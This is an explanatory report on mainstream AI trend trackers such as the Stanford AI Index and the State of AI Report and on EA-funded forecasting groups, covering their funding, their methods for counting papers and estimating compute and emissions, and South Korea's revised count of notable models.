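# Mainstream AI trend trackers: the Stanford AI Index, the State of AI Report, OECD.AI and how they compare with forecasting groups rooted in effective altruism

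## What AI trend trackers are and which forecasting groups they are compared with

An AI trend tracker is a publication or website that regularly publishes figures about artificial intelligence, such as investment, scientific papers, the test scores of new models, new laws, and the share of firms that use the technology. Its staff produce only some of these figures and collect the rest from companies, surveys, patent offices and research groups. They choose which figures to chart and publish them where government advisers and reporters can find them.

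The AI Index is the oldest of the three main trackers in this report. A group around the Stanford computer scientist Yoav Shoham started it as a yearly report in 2017, and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) now publishes it. Nathan Benaich, an investor, and Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, published the first State of AI Report on 29 June 2018. Benaich has been its sole author since 2023, and Air Street Capital, the venture capital firm he founded, produces it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, opened the OECD.AI website in February 2020 to follow up the AI recommendation its members had adopted in 2019.

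AI Impacts, Metaculus, Epoch AI, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute also study how fast AI is advancing, and some of them estimate the probability of future developments. These organisations came out of the effective altruism movement or grew with its funding. They are smaller than the institutions behind the trackers and write for more specialised readers, but the two sets of publications cover many of the same topics and sometimes the same figures.

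### Five kinds of output

An indicator is one measured quantity. For example, the 2025 edition of Benaich's *State of AI Report* states that 44% of US businesses paid for AI tools, up from 5% in 2023. An indicator describes the past or the present, so disputes about this one are about who did the counting and which businesses they looked at.

A composite index combines several indicators into one score. The compiler first rescales each indicator to a common range, for instance by giving the lowest country 0 and the highest 100, then multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index* includes a tool of this sort for comparing countries, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Changing the weights can change the ranking even when the data stay the same. In an invented example, country A has 100 points for investment and 20 for research papers, while country B has 50 and 80.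 With equal weights, B wins 65 to 60. If investment counts for 70% and papers for 30%, A wins 76 to 59.

A prediction names an event and a date but gives no probability, as in "OpenAI will file to sell shares to the public by the end of 2026." Readers can later mark it right or wrong, which makes it more useful than a remark that AI will "transform" something. But it counts the same whether the event was nearly certain or a long shot, so an author who predicts only safe events will look like a good forecaster.

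Adding a probability to the same sentence makes it a probabilistic forecast. Metaculus users gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would file "by 2026", according to Improve the News Foundation's *Metaculus* page. "By 2026" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, and forecasting sites attach long rules to their questions to resolve such ambiguities. A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 40% forecast scores 0.36 if OpenAI files and 0.16 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

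The error is squared so that forecasters get the best average score by stating the true chance of an event. If that chance is q and the forecaster states p, the average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Forecasts that are too extreme or too cautious both worsen the average score. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for forecasting tools (2026) explains that such rules combine two things: whether the forecaster gave high probabilities to what happened, and whether, for example, events given 70% happened about 70% of the time, which is called calibration. Assessing either requires a long run of forecasts.

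A scenario describes one plausible future so that people can plan for it. For example, a scenario might describe a 2030 in which AI progress has stalled, to help a labour ministry plan its training budget. Scenarios usually come in sets and without probabilities. If AI has not stalled by 2030, the scenario can't be called wrong, because it never stated how likely a stall was. This is not a flaw in a planning exercise, but it means that scenarios leave no track record. Coefficient Giving therefore classes scenario analysis as a qualitative method, useful alongside probabilities but different in kind.

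### Effective altruism and the groups that grew out of it

Effective altruism is a movement that took shape around 2010, mainly in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members try to work out, using evidence and arithmetic, how their money or careers can do the most good. Many of them came to rank catastrophes from advanced AI among the most pressing problems, alongside global poverty and the treatment of farm animals, so they had a strong reason to want to know how quickly AI was advancing.

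The largest funder associated with the movement is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and still appears under that name in older grant records. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014. The causes it funds include global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community itself, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

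AI Impacts is the oldest of the five groups. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)* entry. It is known for surveys that ask published AI researchers what they expect from AI, one of which 2,778 researchers answered. AI Impacts lists its supporters as Open Philanthropy, private donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy gave $345,000 for an expert survey alone. New work on the project takes place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a much older organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

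Metaculus runs a website where anyone can put probabilities on questions about world events, and it publishes the combined forecast. Of the forecasting groups, it fits the label "EA-rooted" least well. An astrophysicist, a cosmologist and a data scientist founded it in 2015. It is a public benefit corporation rather than a charity, and it sells services such as forecasting tournaments. It is tied to the movement by funding from Open Philanthropy, which lists five awards to it totaling about $11.9 million. In *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*, Open Philanthropy said its aim was to get better forecasts in fields it cares about, including AI and pandemic preparedness.

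Epoch AI keeps public databases on AI models, the computing power used to train them and data centres, and it builds hard tests such as the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists nine payments from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026. They total $47.8 million, roughly 96% of the donated money for which the list gives an amount. A single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 makes up nearly half of that total. The list leaves out donations under $70,000, and Epoch AI also earns money from contracts, so Coefficient Giving's share of its total income is somewhat lower.

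METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests what the most advanced AI agents can do on a computer and whether their developers could lose control of them. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR has clear roots in effective altruism, since it began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which was set up by Christiano, the co-founder of AI Impacts. Its funding sources are far more mixed than Epoch AI's. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced the first large sum, about $17 million, which came through a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Since then METR has received money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI Security Institute,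 and funds close to effective altruism such as Longview Philanthropy.

METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. In 2025 its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, that she was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits (*ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*). METR now refuses gifts from employees of the frontier companies.

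The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of experts and people with strong forecasting records to estimate probabilities for AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk, according to its *About FRI* page. Its chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who showed that selecting good forecasters, training them and pooling their answers makes forecasts more accurate. The institute names Coefficient Giving and other foundations as its funders. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists the main award, made in February 2025, as $10.08 million over three years, and its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists another $1.07 million for a standing panel of AI experts.

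This funding is less settled than the totals suggest. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, although it still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other programmes, including the one for advanced AI. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, goes further. It argues that forecasting keeps drawing tens of millions of dollars a year because it has become part of the movement's culture, much like living in group houses, and that the large payoff needed to justify the spending has not come. This is one critic's theory of other people's motives, but it is a useful warning against treating the size of the grants as proof that the forecasts are good.

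The word "forecasting" is also imprecise for two of the five groups, Epoch AI and METR, which mostly measure. In the terms used above, the time horizon is an indicator, and it becomes a forecast only when somebody extends the trend line and assigns probabilities. People do this often enough that METR's *Why donate?* describes some of the group's research as central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative effects.

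| Publisher | Who pays | Intended reader | Rhythm | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, AI Index | Philanthropic gifts; supporting partners | Policymakers, researchers, journalists, executives, the public | Yearly since 2017, with no 2020 edition | Indicators; one composite index |
| Air Street Capital, State of AI Report | The firm itself; no sponsorship from AI vendors or labs | Readers in AI research, business and policy | Yearly, in October since 2020 | Indicators; predictions |
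| OECD, OECD.AI | Member governments; a private foundation for the incident monitor | Policymakers | Continuous; the incident monitor daily | Indicators; scenarios |
| AI Impacts | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund, private donors | People making decisions about AI | Irregular | Surveys of researchers, with probabilistic forecasts |
| Metaculus | Coefficient Giving grants; paid services | The public; organisations that commission questions | Continuous | Probabilistic forecasts |
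| Epoch AI | Mainly Coefficient Giving; contracts | The public, governments, companies | Continuous | Indicators |
| METR | Many foundations and individuals; a small European Union contract | The public, governments, AI companies | As studies and models appear | Indicators; risk assessments |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Coefficient Giving and other foundations | Policymakers, nonprofit organisations | Repeated panels; single studies | Probabilistic forecasts |

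### Where the dividing line leaks

The phrase "outside the effective altruism lineage" refers to who started the three trackers and who provides most of their funding. The trackers may still have dealings with groups in that lineage.

The trackers and the forecasting groups share some data. Epoch AI worked with the AI Index on a joint report about the cost of AI development, and the trackers reprint figures from several of the EA-rooted groups. A number that appears both in a Stanford report and on Epoch AI's website may therefore be the same estimate printed twice, in which case the match does not confirm it.

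Money also moves between effective altruism and the mainstream. Open Philanthropy made a grant to the AI Index in 2021. METR has become good at finding mainstream donors, and one reply to Barnes's appeal gave this as part of the reason for individual effective altruists to donate elsewhere. Epoch AI's clients and partners include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the European Union's AI Office.

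The trackers and the forecasting groups are also indirectly linked through people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sits on the steering committee of the AI Index. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round and has also given Epoch AI $600,000. Ian Hogarth, the State of AI Report's other founder, became chair in 2023 of the British government taskforce that grew into the AI Security Institute, which now helps fund METR.

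Some trend trackers and some forecasting groups have financial ties that bear on their independence. Benaich calls the State of AI Report independent because no AI vendor or lab sponsors it, which is fair as far as it goes, but its publisher makes its money by investing in AI companies. Epoch AI discloses that it keeps part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the OECD's incident monitor, according to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and the monitor takes its raw material from a commercial news database. For any particular figure, it is useful to find out who first produced it and who paid for that work, since the name on the report often doesn't show either.

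## The Stanford AI Index

The AI Index grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, in which a new panel of experts assesses how AI is affecting society about every five years. The study is planned to run for a century, and its third panel reported in November 2026. Yoav Shoham's group conceived the Index within AI100 as a yearly collection of data. The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), came out in April 2026 and has nine chapters and more than 400 pages.

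### Who runs it and who pays

The team is small for a report of that size. The 2026 edition lists seven staff members and researchers, two of them students, with Sha Sajadieh as editor-in-chief. The team used ChatGPT and Claude to help copy-edit drafts. A steering committee of 18 oversees the work. Its co-chairs are the computer scientists Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International.

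Most of the committee's members work at universities, but five are listed with companies: Jack Clark (Anthropic), James Manyika (Google), Juan Carlos Niebles (the business software firm Salesforce), Shoham (the AI developer AI21 Labs) and Terah Lyons (the bank JPMorgan Chase). Manyika, Niebles and Shoham are also listed with universities, and Clark with the OECD.

Stanford HAI relies on philanthropy and takes donations for the Index through its website. The 2026 edition also has a page of "supporting partners" that shows their logos but not how much they gave, so readers can't work out what share of the budget comes from companies that sell AI.

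The one grant on the public record is $78,000 from Open Philanthropy, listed in *Stanford University — AI Index*. It was awarded in September 2021 under the funder's programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Its stated purpose was to support the Index's data collection, including data on AI safety and ethics. The grant is small for Open Philanthropy, which has given Epoch AI about 600 times as much. The Index depends on the EA-rooted groups far more for data than for money.

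### Who supplied the figures

Stanford HAI thanks seven organisations for data in the 2026 edition: Epoch AI, GitHub, Lightcast, LinkedIn, Quid, Zeki and McKinsey. Their data appears mostly in the chapters on research and development and on the economy.

The research chapter relies most on Epoch AI, whose staff keep a list of "notable" AI models, chosen for state-of-the-art results, high citation counts or historical importance. The Index's counts of models by country and company come from this list, and its charts of training compute, AI chips and data-centre power come from Epoch AI's other databases.

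GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, counted 5.6 million AI projects in 2025. It found some by their topic labels and others because they depend on certain software libraries. One of those libraries is SciPy, a general toolkit for scientific computing, so some of the 5.6 million probably have little to do with AI. Many are personal experiments. Only 206,880 have at least ten "stars", which other users give to projects they like.

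Zeki, a company that tracks technical talent, contributed data on 658,000 leading AI researchers and developers in 21 countries, not including China. The chapter takes its data on data centres from Cloudscene, a commercial directory, and its data on electricity from the International Energy Agency and several academic papers. The Index's own researchers counted scientific papers and patents and estimated carbon emissions.

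The investment figures in the economy chapter come from Quid, a data analysis company. Quid searched more than 8 million company profiles for the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" and "deep learning", and kept companies that had raised over $1.5 million in the past ten years. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch 2026) gives the resulting total for global private investment in 2025 as $344.7 billion. Because the search selects companies rather than projects, the total can include the whole funding round of a firm that describes itself as an AI company, but it excludes a carmaker's spending on its own AI team.

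Lightcast collects job advertisements from more than 51,000 websites and counts a job as an AI job if the text mentions at least one of over 300 skills. Most are clearly related to AI, such as machine learning or prompt engineering, but the list also includes "Interactive Kiosk", "Remote Sensing" and "Sorting Algorithm", a first-year computer science topic. Lightcast added 24 skills for the 2026 edition. Unless it also recounted earlier years with the longer list, part of any increase in AI jobs comes from the added skills.

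LinkedIn staff contributed to the economy chapter too, and McKinsey provided its yearly survey of how companies use AI. Five people from McKinsey are also listed as contributors to the chapter on responsible AI.

The remaining chapters rely more on published work. The technical performance chapter collects scores from tests that other researchers built. Stanford HAI developed the science chapter with Schmidt Sciences, one of METR's funders. The medicine chapter summarises clinical research, including a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. The public opinion chapter reprints surveys, such as CHIP50, a poll of Americans that breaks down attitudes by state.

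### How 260 million records become a count of AI papers

The count of AI papers is one of the easier figures for an outsider to check, because the Index's researchers built it from open sources and explain the steps in an appendix.

The researchers start from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of more than 260 million scholarly works. OpenAlex sorts these into about 4,500 topics with a machine-learning model that uses each work's title, abstract, journal and citations. They keep the works that OpenAlex places in computer science.

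A program called the CSO Classifier then searches the titles and abstracts for topics listed in the Computer Science Ontology (CSO), a map of about 15,000 research topics in which broad topics branch into narrower ones. AI accounts for 2,369 of them. The classifier first looks for topics that a paper mentions outright, then for topics that it discusses in other words. For the second step it uses word embeddings, which turn words into lists of numbers so that words with similar meanings end up close together. Finally, it merges the two sets, removes topics that don't fit with the rest and adds the broader topics above those that remain. For example, a paper whose abstract mentions only "convolutional networks" could gain "neural networks". The Index's researchers adapted the program to pick out AI and its subtopics.

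OpenAlex's records are sometimes inconsistent about whether a paper appeared in a journal or at a conference. To resolve this, the researchers look up each paper in DBLP, a carefully edited computer science bibliography, using its DOI (a permanent identifier) or, if that fails, its title and year. They then assign each paper to the year of its most recent version and to every country where one of its authors works.

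The AI Index counts about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, up 6.3% from 2023 and more than double the count of about 102,000 in 2013. AI papers now make up 40.9% of the computer science literature in OpenAlex.

This number covers only English-language papers in computer science, so a biologist's paper on predicting protein structures with AI may not be in it. The science chapter counts AI papers in biology and other natural sciences, but for that count the researchers searched a different database, Web of Science, for seven terms such as "deep learning", so the two counts can't be added together or compared. The researchers also dated each paper by its latest version, so a paper posted online in 2022 and published in a journal in 2024 counts toward 2024.

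The world total is still a reasonable guide to growth, since most of these quirks affect every year. National shares are much less reliable, because 39.3% of the 2024 papers have no country recorded, more than twice the share of the leading country, China.

### The carbon estimate for Grok 4

The Index's researchers also produced the emissions estimates themselves, but here they had to guess at many of the inputs. They multiplied the number of chips by the hours of training, the power each chip draws, and the carbon dioxide the local grid emits per unit of electricity.

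Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip runs for 2,400 hours, which makes 240 million chip-hours. If each chip draws 0.4 kilowatts, the training uses 96 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. On a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, this produces 38,400 metric tons of carbon dioxide.

The researchers did this for 52 models with an online calculator that Lacoste and colleagues proposed in 2019. They took the number of chips and the training time from Epoch AI or from the developer's own paper. They inferred the cloud provider from known partnerships and the region from the location of the developer's team. They could therefore assign the wrong power grid to a model whose engineers work in California but whose chips are in Tennessee.

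They also had to enter Nvidia's older A100 in place of newer chips such as the H100, which came out in 2022. Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts and the most powerful version of the H100 at 700. In the example above, H100s running at their full rating would cause 67,200 tons of emissions rather than 38,400, so the substitution can lower an estimate by over 40%. The description of the method also includes no allowance for cooling and networking, although the same chapter's estimate of AI data centres' total power capacity multiplies the chips' power by about 2.5 to cover such overheads.

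The result for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, drew the most attention. The Index estimates the model's training emissions at 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 5,184 tons for GPT-4 and 597 for the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. Lynch, writing for Stanford HAI, likened the Grok 4 figure to the yearly emissions of 17,000 cars.

Five digits are far too many for an estimate of this kind. If the researchers treated Grok 4's chips as A100s when they were H100s, correcting that alone would raise the figure to about 127,000 tons. If they assumed twice as many chip-hours as xAI used, correcting that would halve the figure. The estimate supports the claim that training the largest models now causes tens of thousands of tons of emissions, and probably that Grok 4 caused many times more than GPT-4, but it isn't precise enough to rank models with similar emissions.

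The Index's estimate of water use shows how easily errors get into such comparisons. According to the full report, the water needed to run OpenAI's GPT-4o for a year may exceed the drinking water needs of 1.2 million people. A separately published copy of the research chapter, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives the figure as 12 million. The lower figure is correct, because the Index estimates 1.3 to 1.6 million kilolitres of water use and assumes that a person drinks roughly one kilolitre a year.

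### Estimating compute that companies keep secret

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, poses a similar problem. The Index notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their most resource-intensive models, the amount of training data or the length of training. It says compute nevertheless "can be estimated independently", and takes its estimates from Epoch AI.

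If Epoch AI knows which chips a developer used and for how long, it multiplies the chips' running time by their top speed and by their utilization, the share of that speed they reach in practice. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI had disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to running one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second, so with an assumed utilization of 30%, training took about 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% utilization, and at 50% the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²².

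If the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI can sometimes count the operations from the model's design and its training data. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are words or pieces of words. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

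For many recent models, outsiders know neither the hardware nor the design. Epoch AI can still estimate a model's training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This works only if developers are about equally good at turning compute into ability. If one finds a more efficient way to train, its models score as well as models trained with more compute, and the estimate is too high.

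Epoch AI considers its "Confident" estimates accurate within a factor of 3, its "Likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "Speculative" ones within a factor of 30, in either direction. If a Speculative estimate is 10²⁶ operations, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI's own graph has a small question mark next to models with Speculative estimates. The legend of the Index's chart separates academic models from industrial ones but has no symbol for uncertainty.

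Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of the compute behind AI models. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates for the company's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan also attributed most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms, and compute estimates based on test scores run high when that is the case.

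backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, noted a clarification on Twitter that Anthropic's figure includes post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to reason and to follow instructions. This makes the low number more surprising. As Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains, the first stage accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely much more on later stages and on AI-generated training data. One reply to the post pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶.

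An earlier sign of the same problem came in March 2025, when Anthropic told the business school professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025).

All of this comes from one company describing its own models, and it may not hold for OpenAI or Google. The Index's chart of training compute since 2003 covers about 18 powers of ten, so estimates that are three times too high barely change the trend. But errors of that size matter a great deal for whether American models still use more compute than Chinese ones, or whether a model has crossed a legal threshold such as the 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force.

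### What a yearly rhythm costs

The AI Index is an annual report, so each edition is already partly out of date when it comes out. The 2026 edition also combines data of very different ages.

| Data in the 2026 edition | Latest data from | Age at launch on 13 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers in computer science | December 2024 | 15 months |
| McKinsey's company survey | July 2025 | 8 months |
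| Downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face | August 2025 | 7 months |
| Private investment | December 2025 | 3 months |
| Performance gap between US and Chinese models | March 2026 | A few weeks |

If the next edition comes out in the spring of 2027, the paper counts will be more than two years old by the time new ones replace them. This delay is tolerable for papers, since their number changes by only a few per cent a year, but less so for test scores, which change faster.

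The first of the report's 15 takeaways is that AI capability is accelerating. As part of the evidence, Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real problems in open-source software, rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline within a year. But two months before the report came out, OpenAI, which had helped create the test, said it had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions.

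The Index acknowledges the general problem in its introduction, warning that models are outgrowing the benchmarks and that the measurements are "increasingly difficult to rely on". It is odd, then, that it uses this benchmark for its first takeaway, where a hurried reader will find the score and miss the warning. The takeaway holds up, since models did become much better at programming over that year, but the "near 100%" figure deserves little trust.

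Other results became outdated soon after publication. The fourth takeaway mentions an AI model's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100% on that year's contest, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026).

A yearly report can offer a long series of comparable figures, and Stanford HAI presents the Index as a guide to "long-term patterns underneath the headlines". This works within a single edition, but comparing figures from different editions is risky. The Index has used OpenAlex to count papers only since 2025. Epoch AI keeps adding old models to its list, so the count for a past year can change from one report to the next. The Epoch AI data in the full 2026 report date from 22 April, nine days after the launch, so figures can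 change even within an edition.

### Industry's role and the claim to independence

Stanford HAI calls the Index an "independent initiative" and promises data that are "unbiased" and "rigorously vetted". It also says that much of the data about AI comes from organisations with a stake in the technology's success. An obvious objection is that much of the Index's own data does too. Anthropic and Google have people on the steering committee, and both appear in its charts. GitHub and LinkedIn belong to Microsoft, one of the largest investors in AI. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so a survey showing rapid adoption is good for its business.

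Stanford HAI's recommended citation for the report names all the committee's members as authors, and some of them also contributed to particular chapters. Manyika worked on the chapters on the economy and science, Niebles on technical performance, and Shoham on technical performance and research. Clark and Lyons are not listed as contributors to any chapter. Clark and Manyika are the two members from leading model developers, and neither is listed for the technical performance chapter, which compares models and is where a conflict of interest would be most direct.

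The report shows little sign that companies control its message. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that have stopped disclosing basic facts about their models. It lists Grok 4's emissions among its top takeaways, and it criticises developers for publishing far fewer results on safety tests than on capability tests. A committee that wanted to protect the industry would probably have left these points out.

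The suppliers' influence is harder to rule out because it works through definitions. Quid decides what counts as an AI company and Lightcast decides what counts as an AI job, and their definitions could inflate the totals even if neither company intends any bias. Stanford HAI publishes the data behind its charts, so readers can redraw them. Readers who doubt the count of AI papers can also repeat it by downloading OpenAlex and the CSO Classifier, but they can't check the job figures this way because there is no free copy of Lightcast's billions of advertisements. The appendix states that Lightcast's data capture over 99% of US labour demand, but that estimate comes from Lightcast.

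## Comparing countries: model counts, composite scores and South Korea's correction

On 13 April 2026, the AI Index listed 50 notable AI models from the United States for 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Ten days later, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced that the Korean figure would rise to 8. The ministry had found omissions in the report and asked Stanford HAI for further checks, according to DigitalToday.

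The first version of Stanford HAI's chapter *Research and Development* (2026) used a copy of Epoch AI's database from 12 February. The revised report used a copy from 22 April, and the totals for all three countries went up.

| Notable AI models for 2025 | First version | Revised version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 | 18% |
| China | 30 | 35 | 17% |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 | 60% |
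| Whole list | 95 | 102 | 7% |

South Korea stayed third after the correction but fell slightly further behind the United States, which gained nine models, and China, which gained five. Its own count still changed by far the most in relative terms, because three missing models make a much bigger difference to a country with 5 than to one with 50.

In the table, the three countries gained 17 models between them, but the whole list grew by only 7. Some models count for more than one country, but most of the gap probably arose because Epoch AI had not yet recorded a country for some of the models on its list in February. If so, the first version left out American and Chinese models too.

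The new data also undercut Stanford HAI's finding that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Its original chart of release types showed 95 models for 2025 and 98 for 2024. The revised chart shows 102 for 2025, but the chapter still reports a decline. Stanford HAI warns that the chart's totals may not match those elsewhere in the chapter, so the safest reading is that the number hardly changed.

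### What South Korea made of its numbers

The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* lists the eight models: four from LG AI Research and one each from Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud. LG already had four models in the first version, so the three added later came from the other companies.

This helps to explain the ministry's interest. The government sponsors a project to build Korean foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many uses. After the correction, the list included models from all five participants. The ministry said the world was now recognising the performance of Korean AI.

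The 2024 AI Index listed no Korean foundation models for 2023, compared with 109 for the United States, 20 for China and 8 for the United Kingdom, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford AI Index 2024 Report*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Where is our AI command center?* reports that the ministry and some experts questioned the data. Dr. Kim's Network's *The Sad Reality of Domestic AI* (2024) describes an uproar in which people complained to the Stanford researchers and published the emailed replies.

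The critics had a point. In 2024, Epoch AI recognised two Naver models, HyperCLOVA 82B and HyperCLOVA X, as very large, so South Korea had such models even though the report counted none. The foundation-model count came from a different Stanford database, and the AI Index team has since acknowledged that its sources are mostly in English and underrepresent some countries.

In the 2025 edition, South Korea had one notable model, LG's Exaone 3.5. Canada, Israel and Saudi Arabia also had one each, and France had three. The Asia Business Daily covered the result under the headline *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline*.

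The government was quick to cite the 2026 result. In The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models*, published before the correction, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, credited the new administration's support for AI with "already producing results" and promised further help to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. By August, Bae was telling the cabinet that South Korea had reached that position. Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon on South Korea's 'Top 3' AI Status* lists Stanford's count among the evidence of the country's competitiveness, along with a ranking in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis called it the "clear third".

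Artificial Analysis tests models, whereas the AI Index counts them, and a model can be counted without doing well on any test.

### How a model gets onto the list

Epoch AI adds a model to its database if reliable documents show that it exists, if it learns from data, and if somebody has actually trained it. By June 2026 the database held 3,545 models. A smaller group counts as notable, and Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out six ways to qualify, of which a model needs only one:

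- more than 5,000 citations
- a high training cost
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance at the time on a task of genuine interest
- historical significance
- the judgement of Epoch AI's staff that it is as notable as the others

To meet the cost criterion, a model must have cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained so far, whichever is greater. If the most expensive model cost $500 million, the threshold is $5 million. The criterion measures spending, so a government that pays for enough computing power can put a model on the list even if it performs poorly. Neither The Asia Business Daily nor DigitalToday reports which criterion each Korean model met. Some may well have qualified on performance, but the ministry can't infer that from the count.

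The performance criterion usually requires a record on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark is recognised if it has 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Epoch AI's staff may also accept other convincing evidence, such as a good study of users' preferences.

The citation threshold used to be 1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, and Epoch AI's FAQ page still gives that number. Raising it to 5,000 mostly affects older work, since few papers collect that many citations within a year. A model from last year is more likely to qualify through its cost, number of users or test scores, and the first two favour companies. This probably helps explain why 93 of the 102 notable models for 2025 came from industry alone and only two from universities alone.

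Epoch AI runs an automated Google search every week, and its staff add models they find in the news, benchmark results and research papers. They aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but lesser-known ones can take months. A country whose developers are less well known abroad will therefore tend to look weaker in the first count than in later ones.

These later additions can be large. For 2024, the countries that the press listed from the 2025 edition had a total of 62 models, while the 2026 edition lists 98. Changes in the criteria may explain some of the increase, but the figures for 2025 will probably keep rising too.

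### Which country gets the credit

Stanford HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper that introduced it works for an institution based there, so a model by researchers at a Californian company and a Beijing university counts once for the United States and once for China. In the revised report, the country totals for 2025 add up to 107, five more than the number of models.

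The same thing happens with organisations. Tsinghua University is credited with four notable models for 2025 and the University of Illinois with three, but universities produced only two on their own, so most of these seven credits must come from projects that universities shared with others.

The rule sometimes misses international work. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, but the United Kingdom is credited with only one notable model for 2025, while Google has 14. Nearly all of Google's models must have been credited to the United States alone. Researchers' nationalities, the location of the chips and the source of the funding do not affect the count.

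Stanford HAI says the list is manually curated and "not a census". It is good enough to show that the United States and China dominate, since they hold 94 of the 107 credits and no plausible correction would change that. It also shows that the United States has well over one and a half times as many notable models as China, a ratio that barely changed between the two versions. South Korea's third place looks fairly secure because no other country in the revised chart has more than one model. The order below South Korea is meaningless, since the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Singapore and Hong Kong are tied and a single late addition would put any of them fourth.

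A count also depends on how companies divide their work into releases, since one large release counts as one model however much effort went into it. When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most training compute and includes the others only if they are notable in their own right. OpenAI has 20 notable models for 2025, more than twice as many as South Korea, partly because it released new models often.

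Dividing by population changes the comparison greatly. Using rounded population figures, the United States has about 1.7 notable models per 10 million people, Singapore 1.6, South Korea 1.5 and China 0.25. Singapore overtakes South Korea even though it has one model and South Korea has eight. Singapore did not appear in the first version of the chapter.

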